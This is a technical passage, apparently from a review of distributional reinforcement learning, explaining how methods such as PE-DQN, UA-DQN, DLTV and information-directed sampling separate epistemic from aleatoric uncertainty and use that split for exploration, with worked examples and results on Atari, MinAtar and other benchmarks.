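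To check that the projections generalise differently, Zanger and colleagues placed agents in a large grid without rewards and had them always take the action whose predicted distribution had the highest variance, skewness or kurtosis. How much of the grid an agent explored depended strongly on its projection. The projection made little difference when agents maximised the mean instead.

The shared target brings back the problem of the unpulled lever. If both networks fit the target closely, they agree, even when the target is wrong. Their disagreement therefore measures temporal-difference error, the gap between a prediction and its Bellman target, rather than the prediction's distance from the true return distribution. Separate targets would avoid this. In a 2023 preprint of the same work, Zanger and colleagues say they kept the shared target because earlier research had found that pooling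 predictions into one target reduces overestimation and makes learning more stable.

Their correction rests on an inequality:

total error(s, a) ≤ one-step error(s, a) + cγ · E[total error(s′, a′)]

The total error is the Wasserstein distance from the current prediction to the distribution the ensemble would eventually settle on. The constant c depends on the projections. The inequality has the form of a Bellman equation, with the one-step error in place of the reward. PE-DQN therefore treats the disagreement between its networks as a reward and learns a second value function from it, which serves as the exploration bonus. The agent picks the action with the highest mean return plus weighted bonus.

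On a grid task called deep sea, the disagreement between the networks faded wherever the agent had been often, roughly in line with visit counts. The learned bonus faded more slowly at the starting state, which the agent visits in every episode but cannot value correctly until it knows what lies at the far end.

The bonus may still be larger than necessary. It is a sum of distances, which behave like standard deviations, so it is large enough to cover the case where all the errors point in the same direction. Along a chain of ten independent errors of similar size, it could be about three times too large. The bonuses that O'Donoghue and colleagues criticised are too large for the same reason.

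Even so, PE-DQN did well in tests. Zanger and colleagues compared it with bootstrapped DQN with prior functions, with an information-directed agent, and with the agent of Mavrin and colleagues, which takes its bonus from the spread of a single return distribution:

| Test | Result for PE-DQN |
|---|---|
| bsuite, 468 small environments | Strongest in exploration, and ahead in several other categories |
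| Deep sea, grids up to 100 × 100 | About half the median number of unrewarded episodes |
| VizDoom, finding an object in a 3D maze at three levels of difficulty | The only agent to find the object in all ten runs at every level |

On bsuite, PE-DQN needed only four networks, two for the return and two for the bonus, while the bootstrapped agent used 20. On deep sea, removing either of its main ideas made exploration clearly worse. This happened when two C51 networks or two QR-DQN networks replaced the mixed pair, and when the mixed pair trained on separate targets and used its raw disagreement as the bonus. All the agents, including PE-DQN, also used random prior functions, which are another source of diversity, so the scores do not isolate the effect of using different projections.

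Different projections also leave some disagreement that more data cannot remove. Suppose an action always ends the episode with a reward of exactly 2.98. QR-DQN can place all of its values there, but C51 has to split the probability between 2.8 and 3.2, as in the earlier example. The two networks' distributions therefore stay a Wasserstein distance of about 0.2 apart. The agent would treat this as a lack of knowledge, and the learned bonus would carry it back to earlier states. A finer grid reduces this disagreement, and Zanger and colleagues also reduce the weight of the bonus over the first third of training.

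## Separating lack of knowledge from chance

Suppose an agent draws many networks from its posterior and lists their predictions for one action in a table, with one row per network and one column per quantile of the return. The values vary along a row because the return depends on chance, and down a column because there is not enough data to determine which network is right.

Clements and colleagues define the two kinds of uncertainty as two variances in this table. With yᵢ(θ) for the i-th quantile from the network with parameters θ:

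- epistemic variance = the average over i of the variance of yᵢ(θ) across θ
- aleatoric variance = the variance over i of the average of yᵢ(θ) across θ

The agent estimates epistemic uncertainty by calculating the variance of each column and averaging those variances. To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, it averages each column to get a single set of quantiles, then measures the spread of that set.

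For the right lever, each row is all zeros or all tens, so every column has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25. The epistemic variance is therefore 25 and the aleatoric variance is 0. For the left lever, the total variance is also 25, but the values within each column barely vary, so almost all of it is aleatoric.

### Why the two parts add up

Let ȳᵢ be the average of column i and m the average of the whole table. The distance of any entry from m splits into two steps:

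yᵢ(θ) − m = [yᵢ(θ) − ȳᵢ] + [ȳᵢ − m]

Squaring both sides and averaging over the table gives the total variance on the left. On the right, the square of the first bracket averages to the epistemic variance, and the square of the second averages to the aleatoric variance. The product of the two brackets averages to zero because, within each column, the second bracket is constant and the first averages to zero. This decomposition is known as the law of total variance.

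The variances add up, but an agent need not act on their sum. In *SENTINEL*, Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2022) treat the sum as a special case of a more general composite risk. In *A unified uncertainty-aware exploration*, Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2024) argue that adding the two leads to excessive risk-taking.

### Why one network overstates chance

An agent with a single network might take the variance of its quantiles as the aleatoric variance. On average this is too high. The law of total variance also works by rows, where the total is the average variance within a row plus the variance of the row means. Setting the two versions equal gives

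average variance within a row = aleatoric variance + (epistemic variance − variance of the row means)

The bracket is never negative, because the variance of an average cannot exceed the average of the variances. It is zero only if the networks' distributions differ only by a shift. Otherwise the networks also make errors in the shape of their distributions, and those errors look like chance. If an action always returns 5 and each network's quantiles scatter around 5 in a different pattern, each row has some spread even when the column averages are all 5.

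Two networks are enough to remove the bias. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the quantiles from two independent draws. The estimators are:

- for the epistemic variance, half the average over i of (aᵢ − bᵢ)²
- for the aleatoric variance, the covariance of aᵢ and bᵢ over i

The difference between two independent draws of the same quantity has a mean of zero and twice the variance of one draw, so half its expected square equals the column's variance. The covariance works because the errors of the two networks are independent. In the expected product of aᵢ and bᵢ, each factor can therefore be replaced by its average, ȳᵢ, which leaves the variance of the ȳᵢ. The variance of a single network's quantiles also includes squared errors, which do not average to zero.

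Take two networks with four quantiles each:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Network B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| Squared difference | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | |

The estimated epistemic variance is half of 3.5, or 1.75. The deviations from the mean are −3, −1, 1 and 3 for one network and −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for the other. Their products are 4.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 4.5, which average to a covariance of 2.5. This is the estimated aleatoric variance. The networks' individual estimates are 5 and 1.25, which differ by a factor of four.

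The proof covers only variances. An agent that penalises the standard deviation has to take the square root of the variance estimate, which is too low on average even when the variance estimate is unbiased. The covariance can also be negative for a pair of networks whose quantiles are out of order, and the agent then has to set it to zero before taking the root.

### What the definitions count

An agent that wants the highest average return needs to know how unsure it is about the mean. In the example, the means are 3 and 4.5, and half their squared difference is 1.125, not 1.75. The remaining 0.625 is doubt about the shape of the distribution. It is also the amount by which the average single-network variance, 3.125, exceeds the covariance. The same total of 4.25 therefore splits in two ways:

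| Where doubt about shape goes | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| To the epistemic part, as in Clements and colleagues | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| To the aleatoric part | 1.125 | 3.125 |

Doubt about shape is real ignorance and more data reduces it, so the names fit the upper row better. This doubt also matters to an agent that avoids bad outcomes, but it distracts exploration aimed at the mean, sometimes badly. After 400 pulls of the left lever, an ideal Bayesian agent would put the chance of a zero payoff at 50%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. It would be certain that quantiles well below the 50% level are 0 and those well above it are 10, but the few near the middle could be either. Averaged over all levels, this gives an epistemic variance of about 1.4. The variance of the agent's belief about the mean is 0.25², or 0.0625, which is more than twenty times smaller. The ratio also grows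 with experience. Four times as many pulls cut the variance of the belief to a quarter but only halve the epistemic variance, because the band of uncertain quantiles narrows in proportion to the standard error. An exploration rule that relied on the epistemic variance would keep returning to the left lever for longer than doubt about the average payoff could justify.

The estimate can also mistake lack of knowledge for chance. If two networks both output their quantiles in the right order, the covariance between them is at least zero, and it is positive whenever both sets of quantiles have any spread. Suppose an action always returns 5, the agent has never tried it, and the networks output (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 7, 9, 11). The covariance, which is the estimated aleatoric variance, is 2.5, even though the action has no randomness. Clements and colleagues argue that without data nothing distinguishes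 one quantile from another, so all the variance is epistemic. This is true of freshly initialised outputs, but a network that has learned to order its quantiles in familiar states may well do the same in unfamiliar ones, and the likelihood that Clements and colleagues use favours ordered quantiles. Averaging over more networks would not help, because if each network's quantiles are in increasing order, their averages across networks are too.

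Bellman targets can also make the agent's lack of knowledge about one action look like chance in the action before it. The two networks share their targets, so their estimates for "walk" agree even when the lever at the end of it is unknown. Suppose the QR-DQN network's untrained quantiles for the right lever are 2, 4, 6 and 8. With γ = 0.9, the targets for "walk" are 1.8, 3.6, 5.4 and 7.2. After 400 walks both networks reproduce these targets closely, so the epistemic variance is near 0 and the aleatoric variance is about 4, although this spread comes from the lever's untrained quantiles.

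### How much two networks can tell

An unbiased estimate can still be poor in any given case. Two draws for the right lever agree half the time, both 0 or both 10, and the estimated epistemic variance is then 0. When they differ, it is 50. The average is the correct value, 25, but half of all agents would see no reason to pull a lever they know nothing about.

Clements and colleagues show that if the errors in different quantiles are uncorrelated, this noise disappears as the number of quantiles grows, and a few tens are enough. They acknowledge that outputs of one network may be correlated, for example when a network overestimates all its quantiles at once. If both networks do this, the epistemic estimate is too low. To support the assumption of uncorrelated errors, they cite a result for infinitely wide networks and a toy problem in which one wide network with several outputs gave roughly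 the same range of predictions as several separate networks.

If the errors in 50 quantiles were independent, they would largely cancel in the mean, whose variance would be one fiftieth of the epistemic variance. A side effect of the assumption is that the estimator is precise when most of what it measures is irrelevant to the mean, but noisy when all of it is relevant, as for the right lever.

Rough estimates were still useful in their early tests. In one, an agent saw the features of a mushroom and had to decide whether to eat it. Thompson sampling did about as well with the two-network estimate as with dropout or Bayes by Backprop, which learns a mean and a variance for every weight. In another, they tracked a trained agent's epistemic estimate through an episode of the Atari game Breakout, with 5% random actions. The estimate rose when a random move had put the agent in a position it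 could not recover from and when the agent nearly missed the ball. It was very high when a rendering fault hid the ball behind some bricks. That last case is hard to classify because the agent lacked experience with such screens, but seeing more of them would not reveal where the ball is.

### UA-DQN

The 2020 version of the work turned the estimates into an agent, UA-DQN, short for uncertainty-aware DQN. A QR-DQN network supplies the mean return μ of each action, and two auxiliary networks, trained with the anchoring method of Pearce and colleagues, supply the two variances. For each action, the agent then

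1. subtracts λ times the aleatoric standard deviation from μ,
2. draws a value from a normal distribution centred on the result, with β times the epistemic variance as its variance,

and takes the action with the highest draw. The constant λ sets how strongly the agent avoids chance, and β sets how much it explores.

Suppose the action in the worked example has μ = 3.75 and the alternative is known to return 3.5. With β = 0.2, the draw has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 1.75), about 0.59. At λ = 0, the agent chooses the uncertain action 66% of the time. At λ = 0.5, the mean of the draw drops by 0.79 to 2.96, and the agent chooses that action 18% of the time.

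Clements and colleagues tested the penalty in a small gridworld with a cliff. Their larger experiment used MinAtar, a set of five Atari games reduced to 10 × 10 grids, with λ = 0. They trained UA-DQN, DQN, QR-DQN and bootstrapped DQN for 5 million steps with ten random seeds per game. They chose β = 0.2 on Breakout and kept it for the other four games. UA-DQN outperformed the other agents on the suite. At the end of training, it still chose an action other than the one with the highest estimated mean 10 to 20% of the time. DQN and QR-DQN, whose ε had fallen to 0.03 after the first 100,000 steps, did so at most 3% of the time.

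With λ at zero, the aleatoric estimate had no influence on the agent's choices. The scores are therefore evidence for Thompson sampling with the epistemic estimate, but they don't show whether separating that estimate from chance made the difference. Comparing UA-DQN with an agent that sampled from the total variance, or with one that used only the disagreement between the two networks' means, would have helped test this. UA-DQN also explored much more than two of its rivals late in training, so some of its advantage may be due to how much it explored rather than where it directed that exploration.

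### Checking the estimates against experience

An epistemic estimate should be high where data are scarce and fall as data accumulate. Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021) checked this for UA-DQN's estimates in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*. They intended a different use for the estimates, which was to show a doctor both the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty of a treatment recommendation. High aleatoric uncertainty would be a reason to watch the patient closely, and high epistemic uncertainty would be a reason to give the recommendation little weight.

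In a deterministic 7 × 7 grid, transitions from the central state were stored with a probability of only 1%. The epistemic estimate was high in that state, while the aleatoric estimate was small and nearly uniform across the grid. A second grid had a path along a cliff and a wind that blew the agent over the edge with a probability of 20%. In this grid, the aleatoric estimate fell as the agent approached the goal, because it had fewer gusts left to face. The epistemic estimate was highest in the distant states that the agent had rarely reached.

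Their third test used intensive care records of patients with sepsis, condensed into 752 states and 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses. States with many visits mostly had low epistemic uncertainty, and high values occurred only in less visited states. The text describes these as visits in the patient records, but according to the plot's caption they came from simulated runs of the learned policy, which would be a weaker check. The aleatoric estimate was not checked, because nobody knows the true spread of outcomes for these patients. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) audits how reliable such estimates are.

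*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* compared four ways of adding uncertainty estimates to DQN, with less encouraging results. Dropout and an ensemble used the split in the lower row of the table above, with the variance of the predicted means as epistemic uncertainty and the average predicted spread as aleatoric. Deep kernel learning passes a network's features to a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. PostNet, an evidential network, estimates how densely the training data cover the features of a state and treats that density as a count of observations, which it weighs against a vague prior.

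The researchers trained each agent on three control tasks (CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander) with five seeds. They tracked the epistemic estimate during training, then fed the agents noise in place of states to see whether the estimate would rise.

| Method | Separates the two kinds | Epistemic estimate fell during training | Flagged noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Yes | No | Poorly |
| Ensemble | Yes | No | Poorly |
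| Deep kernel learning | No | No | Well |
| PostNet | Yes | Yes | Well |

It was predictable that dropout would not settle, since Osband and colleagues had proved that its spread need not shrink with data. The ensemble's failure is more surprising. It may have happened because returns grow as an agent improves, and disagreement in points can grow with them even when it shrinks as a share of the return.

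The clearest finding supports separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. For all three methods that separate them, agents that chose actions by sampling from the epistemic distribution learned much faster than those that sampled from the aleatoric one. They also performed better when the researchers disturbed the states, actions or dynamics at test time. This held for dropout and the ensemble too, so an estimate can be good enough to rank a handful of actions and still fail to detect unfamiliar situations.

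### Estimates from a single network

Evidential methods like PostNet do without disagreement between networks. The idea is to have one network output the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances. In the usual form, due to earlier work on regression, there are four parameters. Besides the predicted mean γ (not the discount factor here), they are a shape α, a scale β (not UA-DQN's constant) and a number v that acts as a count of virtual observations:

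- aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)
- epistemic variance = β / (v(α − 1))

The epistemic variance is thus the aleatoric variance divided by v. For the left lever, a variance of 25 and a count of 400 give 0.0625, which is the squared standard error of the average payoff. But the network learns v from a loss that penalises confidence when predictions are poor, so v is not a real count.

In *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024) built CEQR-DQN, an agent that replaces UA-DQN's two auxiliary networks with an evidential output. They added a calibration step based on conformal inference, a statistical method that adjusts prediction intervals until they contain a chosen share of the observed values, here 90%. The agent learns estimates of γ for the 5th and 95th percentiles and uses the average gap between them as its aleatoric uncertainty. Its epistemic uncertainty is the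 average width of a band extending one evidential standard deviation on either side of each estimate.

These are distances, not variances, so they no longer add up to a total variance. The agent still uses the epistemic width, times a constant, as the variance of its Thompson draw. Doubling all rewards would double the width but quadruple a variance. The amount of exploration therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, which may be one reason the constant needed separate tuning for each game.

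Stutts and colleagues compared CEQR-DQN with UA-DQN on MinAtar, over 2.5 million frames and 25 seeds. They report considerably faster learning and these highest scores in a single episode:

| Game | CEQR-DQN | UA-DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 158 | 95 |
| Breakout | 4,481 | 2,457 |
| Freeway | 65 | 69 |
| Seaquest | 199 | 95 |
| Space Invaders | 4,677 | 2,231 |

The comparison was not quite even, because CEQR-DQN's exploration constant varied by game, from 0.0002 in Freeway to 0.01 in Breakout, while UA-DQN's stayed at 0.2. Stutts and colleagues also switched off sticky actions, a MinAtar feature that makes the agent repeat its previous action 10% of the time. This removed one source of the chance that the agents were designed to handle. The weight on aleatoric uncertainty was again zero, so neither round of MinAtar results provides evidence about using that estimate.

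The calibration comes with a guarantee in ordinary prediction problems, where new data resemble the old. Stutts and colleagues concede that the guarantee may fail in reinforcement learning, because an exploring agent keeps reaching states unlike those it has trained on. The intervals are meant to cover 90% of the Bellman targets, which are partly the agent's own predictions, so even intervals that achieve this can miss the returns the agent later receives.

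### Choosing what to learn from

Separated estimates can also guide which stored transitions an agent trains on. Prioritised experience replay, a common addition to DQN since 2016, selects transitions in proportion to the size of their temporal-difference error. This rule works poorly for the left lever. Every pull misses the predicted average of 5 by 5 points, so the agent would keep replaying those pulls long after it had stopped learning from them.

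Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, replaced the error with an estimate of how much a transition can teach. Suppose the agent's belief about a mean has variance E and an observation of it carries noise of variance A. One observation reduces the variance of the belief to EA/(E + A). If E is 4, it falls to 0.8 when A is 1, but only to 3.85 when A is 100. The information gained is

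½ · log(1 + E/A)

so the value of a transition depends on both kinds of uncertainty. Replaying by epistemic uncertainty alone gave unsatisfactory results.

For A they use the aleatoric variance of Clements and colleagues. For E they extend the epistemic variance, because ensemble members that start out identical, or converge on the same wrong answer, would show no disagreement. They begin from the average squared distance between the target and all the quantiles of all the networks, which splits into three parts:

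(target − overall mean)² + epistemic variance + aleatoric variance

E is the sum of the first two, the squared error and the epistemic variance. Including the squared error catches errors that the networks share, but it also counts some chance as lack of knowledge, because a noisy target can lie far from the mean even when the mean is right. For a well-learned left lever, the squared error is 25 on every pull and A is about 25, so the priority is ½ log 2, or 0.35, and never falls to zero. Dividing by A keeps this effect small. Suppose another lever always pays 10, but the networks predict 5 on average, with an epistemic variance of 4 and an aleatoric variance of 1. Its error is also 5, so ordinary prioritised replay would give both levers the same priority. The new rule gives this lever a priority of ½ log 30, or 1.70, about five times that of the left lever.

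In a task with five levers of equal average payoff and increasing noise, replay by error favoured the noisiest levers, while the new rule favoured the stable ones. The new rule's estimates were almost as accurate as those of a rule given the true error of each estimate. In a gridworld with random rewards near the start and a large fixed reward at the end, replay by error concentrated on the random rewards, while the new rule concentrated on the later part of the route.

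Carrasco-Davis and colleagues then trained a QR-DQN agent with ten output heads on 57 Atari games, with three seeds. Its median score was higher than those of QR-DQN and several agents with error-based replay. One of these agents had the same ten heads and differed only in how it chose transitions to replay, a kind of control that the MinAtar experiments lacked. The gains were large in games such as Asterix and Chopper Command, and the losses in games such as Breakout were smaller. In a timing test on Pong, the ensemble took about 12% longer per iteration than plain QR-DQN on a GPU and about 60% longer on a CPU.

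A newer method instead keeps the temporal-difference error and corrects it for reliability. *Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay* (ICLR 2026) gives a theoretical argument that this makes learning more efficient than prioritizing replay by the raw error.

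## Exploring with a return distribution

An agent with an accurate return distribution could try to explore by drawing one return for each action and taking the action with the highest draw. This resembles Thompson sampling, except that Thompson sampling draws from the agent's beliefs about average returns. Osband and colleagues showed how much the difference matters with an agent that already knows the exact return distributions of two actions. One action gives a return of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the other always gives 1 − ε, where ε is less than ½.

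The sure payment is better on average by ½ − ε. An agent that samples its beliefs about the averages always draws ½ for the gamble and 1 − ε for the sure payment, because it has no doubt about either, so it never gambles. An agent that samples returns draws a 1 for the gamble half of the time. That beats 1 − ε, so it gambles on half of all steps, and its expected loss per step is

½ · (½ − ε)

With ε = 0.1, the agent loses 0.2 points per step, or 200 of the 900 points it could have earned over 1,000 steps. More experience can't reduce the loss, since the agent has nothing left to learn. The Double Uncertain Value Network has the same fault in stochastic environments.

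### Spread that comes from the policy

Optimism about returns is easier to justify when the agent's own behaviour causes the spread. Suppose an agent can leave a building by an exit that always gives a reward of 4, or enter a room with four doors, one of which gives 10 while the others give nothing. While the agent still picks doors at random, its return from entering the room is 10 with probability ¼ and 0 otherwise, with a mean of 2.5. An agent that compares means therefore takes the exit. An agent that favours high possible returns enters the room instead, and after a few visits it can learn which door gives 10 and choose it every time.

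If the prize moved between doors at random from one episode to the next, the return distribution would look the same, but the agent could never average more than 2.5. It would lose 1.5 points per episode for as long as it stayed optimistic.

Nikolov and colleagues mention two works from 2018, including one by Moerland and colleagues, in which agents acted optimistically on the return distribution in deterministic environments. There, the optimism should fade without a schedule, because the distribution's spread disappears once the policy and the estimates settle.

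In Q-learning, random choices do not enter the target directly, so a wide distribution for an action mostly means that the agent is still revising that action's value, which may go down as well as up.

### A bonus that fades with time

Mavrin and colleagues wanted to use the spread of QR-DQN's quantiles as an exploration bonus even where the environment contains chance. They began with a test in which the obvious version fails. An agent chooses among ten arms, the usual name for the options in a bandit problem, where each choice brings an immediate reward and there are no later states. The arms' average rewards come from a standard normal distribution. The rewards of the best arm have a standard deviation of 1, and those of the other nine have a standard deviation of 5. The agent picks the arm with the highest

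estimated mean + c · estimated standard deviation

Once the estimates are accurate, the best arm gets a bonus of c and every other arm gets 5c. The best of ten draws from a standard normal distribution exceeds the second best by about 0.54 on average, so in a typical run the agent settles on a wrong arm unless c is below 0.54/4, or about 0.13.

Their remedy was to replace the constant c with a multiplier that shrinks over time:

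cₜ = c · √(log t / t)

Here t is the time step. Mavrin and colleagues took the rate from the theory of quantile regression, which describes how quickly the error in an estimated quantile falls. The part of the spread that comes from chance never decreases, but the multiplier shrinks its contribution to the bonus towards zero. With this schedule, the agent did far better on the ten arms.

They also replaced the variance with a measure of the upper tail alone, on the argument that an optimist should care about how good an outcome might be. For N quantiles θ₁ to θ_N, where N is even, it is

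σ₊² = (1/2N) · Σ (θᵢ − θ_{N/2})², summed from i = N/2 to N

Suppose one action has the quantiles 4, 5, 6 and 13, and another has 1, 8, 9 and 10. Both have a mean of 7 and a variance of 12.5. But σ₊ is 2.85 for the first action, which has a long upper tail, and 0.79 for the second, which has a long lower tail, so the agent prefers the first. The complete method, decaying left truncated variance (DLTV), takes the action with the highest sum of mean and cₜσ₊ and makes no ε-greedy moves.

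The evidence for the upper-tail measure is harder to interpret than the evidence for the schedule. In another bandit test, Mavrin and colleagues gave the best arm a long lower tail and the other nine a long upper tail. The upper-tail bonus clearly beat the ordinary variance bonus. Mavrin and colleagues don't explain this result, which is surprising because σ₊ is larger for the nine arms that the agent should avoid.

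On 49 Atari games, with three runs per game, DLTV collected an average of 483% more reward during training than QR-DQN. It won 12 of the 14 games that the researchers classed as hard. The median score relative to human players also rose significantly, which matters because a few games in which the baseline scores almost nothing can heavily affect an average of percentages. In Venture, one of the hard games, performance fell sharply when the researchers held the multiplier constant.

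They also tested DLTV in CARLA, a 3D driving simulator, where the agent received a small reward for progress and lost a point for each infraction. DLTV reached near-optimal rewards about twice as fast as QR-DQN. Mavrin and colleagues then let the trained network drive for 1,000 episodes in each of two ways, choosing actions by the mean return or by the 10% quantile. They reported the average distance between infractions, from which the approximate counts follow:

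| Infraction | Choosing by the 10% quantile (105 km) | Choosing by the mean (99 km) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in the opposite lane | 23 | 73 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0 | 28 |
| Hitting a car | 150 | 64 |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 2 | 6 |

The cautious driver hit cars more than twice as often as the other driver, but with less than half the average impact. Both committed about the same number of infractions overall, so the quantile changed the kind of infraction more than the number.

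DLTV's main weakness as an exploration method is that its schedule depends on total time, not on where the agent has been. The Atari experiments used c = 50, so if t counts the agent's steps, the multiplier was about 4.2 after 1,000 steps, 0.19 after a million and 0.06 at the end of training. An agent that enters a new room after a million steps applies the same multiplier of 0.19 there as in rooms it has crossed thousands of times. The raw spread does not make up for this, because in unfamiliar states it depends on where the untrained quantiles happen to lie.

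One alternative is to count visits. Osband and colleagues gave a DQN agent a bonus of β/√N(s) on their grid tasks, where N(s) is the true number of visits to a state. This agent scaled much worse than their ensemble with prior functions. One explanation they offer is that such bonuses pass uncertainty back inefficiently over many steps.

### Varying the attitude to risk

A bonus for spread always favours high-variance actions, even if it fades over time. While the multiplier is large, the agent collects most of its data from these actions and learns little about the rest. Cho and colleagues (2023) made this argument against one-sided optimism in *Pitfall of Optimism*. Their agent randomises its risk criterion instead, so it sometimes favours wide distributions and sometimes narrow ones.

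In a simplified version, the agent scores each action by its mean plus k standard deviations and draws a new k uniformly between −1 and 1 for each choice. If a noisy and a quiet action have the same mean, the agent picks each half the time, whereas with any fixed positive k it would always pick the noisy one. The left lever scores 5 + 5k, so it beats a lever that always pays 6 whenever k exceeds 0.2, which is 40% of the time. For the agent to settle on the better lever, the range of k has to shrink on a schedule. Randomising k this way removes the bias towards noise, but it does not direct the agent to the actions it knows least about.

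### Information-directed sampling

An agent that also has a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty can instead use the return distribution to judge how much it can learn from trying an action once more, since a noisy return reveals less about the average than a less noisy one. Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling don't account for this difference. Information-directed sampling, a method from bandit research, does so by weighing how much reward the agent may lose by taking an action against how much it may learn. Nikolov and colleagues built a deep Q-learning version.

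Their agent takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each action's Q-value from the ten heads of a bootstrapped DQN. The true regret of an action, meaning how much worse it is than the best action, is unknown. The agent uses a cautious substitute:

Δ(a) = max [μ(a′) + λσ(a′)] − [μ(a) − λσ(a)]

where the maximum runs over all actions a′. This is the gap between the highest value that any action could plausibly have and the lowest value that this action could plausibly have. The information gain is

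I(a) = log(1 + σ(a)² / ρ(a)²)

Here ρ² is the variance of the action's return distribution, divided by the average variance across all available actions. An extra C51 output supplies the distribution. The agent takes the action with the lowest Δ²/I. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues later used the same ratio of epistemic to aleatoric variance to choose what an agent replays.

Suppose λ = 1 and the agent has three actions. Its value estimate is well established for one action and equally uncertain for the other two, one of which has much noisier returns. The return variances are 4, 4 and 16, which average 8.

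| | μ | σ | ρ² | Δ | I | Δ²/I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.077 | 18.7 |
| Unfamiliar, quiet | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.20 | 7.3 |
| Unfamiliar, noisy | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.10 | 14.6 |

The agent tries the quiet unfamiliar action. An upper confidence bound of μ + σ would be 7 for both unfamiliar actions, so it would not favor either. Noise delays exploration here but does not prevent it. Once the agent has learned that the quiet action is worth about 5 and its σ has fallen to 0.2, the noisy action has the lowest ratio and the agent tries it.

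The rule fails when an action has almost no noise, because the information gain then grows without limit. Nikolov and colleagues set a floor of 0.25 on ρ² to keep the agent from choosing such actions too often. Removing the floor changed the average score by only 23 percentage points.

They compared two versions on 55 Atari games. C51-IDS is the agent described above, and DQN-IDS treats ρ² as 1 for every action. Scores are percentages of a human player's:

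| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped DQN | 553% | 139% |
| C51 | 721% | 178% |
| DQN-IDS | 757% | 187% |
| QR-DQN | 888% | 193% |
| IQN | 1,048% | 218% |
| C51-IDS | 1,058% | 253% |

DQN-IDS has the same architecture as bootstrapped DQN, which explores by Thompson sampling, so its advantage over bootstrapped DQN comes mostly from the exploration rule and perhaps partly from a different optimiser. Comparing DQN-IDS with C51-IDS is more informative about return distributions. Learning a distribution usually improves the features a network learns, but C51-IDS's extra output sent no training signal into the shared layers. Its gain over DQN-IDS of about 300 points in the mean should therefore come from using the return variance to choose actions. The MinAtar experiments with UA-DQN provided no such evidence.

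The table reports each agent's best evaluation score from a run of 200 million training frames. After every million frames, the researchers froze the agent and measured its average score over 500,000 frames of play. This protocol is generous because the best of about 200 noisy measurements is higher than the agent's typical score, and an agent whose performance later collapsed would keep its peak score. The results for the two IDS agents are averages over three seeds.

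It is also unclear what the return variance measured, because Atari games have little randomness and other factors can widen a learned distribution. DLTV also improved on its baseline in Atari, although it favors exploring actions with wide return distributions, whereas C51-IDS discourages it. We can't tell from these scores alone which interpretation of a wide distribution is better.

### A belief over the probabilities

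The agents described so far combine a return distribution with an exploration schedule or a separate ensemble. *Exploring Uncertainty in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Antonov and Dayan, 2024) instead represents uncertainty about the return distribution itself. Its method, Bayesian categorical Q-learning, uses fixed atoms, as C51 does, but learns a posterior distribution over the atoms' probabilities rather than a single estimate of them. The method uses tables, not neural networks.

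The belief is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities. It has one positive number αₘ for each atom, which acts as a count of the returns seen there. If A is the sum of these counts, the expected probability of atom m is αₘ/A. A return that lands on an atom adds 1 to its count, and a return between two atoms splits the 1 between them in proportion to closeness. From the Dirichlet's covariances, it follows that

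variance of the belief about the mean = variance of the expected return distribution / (A + 1)

For the left lever, with counts of 200 at 0 and 200 at 10, this is 25/401, or about 0.062. As the counts grow, the return distribution stays just as wide, but uncertainty about its mean decreases. The agent's step size also shrinks automatically, because each new return carries less weight.

Most steps do not reveal a complete return, so the agent computes the belief it would hold after each return that its prediction for the next state allows. It weights these beliefs by the predicted probabilities and fits one Dirichlet distribution to the mixture. The fit is approximate, as in the 1998 method by Dearden, Friedman and Russell. Antonov and Dayan extend that method and drop its assumption that returns are normally distributed.

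To explore, the agent adds to each action's mean the value of perfect information, the expected benefit of learning that action's true average. Information has value only if it would change the agent's choice:

- For the action that currently looks best, the gain is the amount by which its true average falls below the estimate for the second-best action, if it does.
- For any other action, the gain is the amount by which its true average exceeds the estimate for the best action, if it does.

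The agent averages these gains over its beliefs. The two levers both have an estimated average of 5, and we treat the left one as the current best. The right lever's true average is 10 with probability ½, which would be a gain of 5, so information about it is worth 2.5. The left lever's estimate has a standard error of 0.25, and information about it is worth only about 0.1, so the agent pulls the right lever.

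Antonov and Dayan applied the same rule to two ordinary distributional agents, one with atoms and one with quantiles. These agents have no beliefs about averages, so the rule used their return distributions instead, treating each possible return as if it might be the action's true average. The left lever's returns are 0 or 10, so its information seems to be worth 2.5 after any number of pulls. The ordinary agents therefore kept overestimating the value of information, while the Bayesian agents' estimates fell almost to zero.

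This mistake can make the agent choose the worse lever forever. Against a lever known to pay 6 every time, the left lever would score 7, which is 5 plus a mistaken bonus of 2. The problem is the same as in Osband and colleagues' gamble, but worse, because the agent takes the inferior option every time instead of half the time.

In the actual experiment, however, the ordinary agent with atoms did at least as well as its Bayesian counterpart. The task had two loops of states, both leading back to the start. One ended in a reward from a normal distribution with a mean of 5. The other ended in a reward with two peaks, and a wrong move at any point along it sent the agent back with nothing. Antonov and Dayan ran each agent for 4,000 trials in the same 40 versions of the task:

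| Agent | Share of episodes with the best route | Reward, first 2,000 trials | Reward, last 2,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical | 0.93 | 2,277 | 2,360 |
| Bayesian categorical | 0.84 | 2,094 | 2,378 |
| Quantile | 0.80 | 2,090 | 2,354 |
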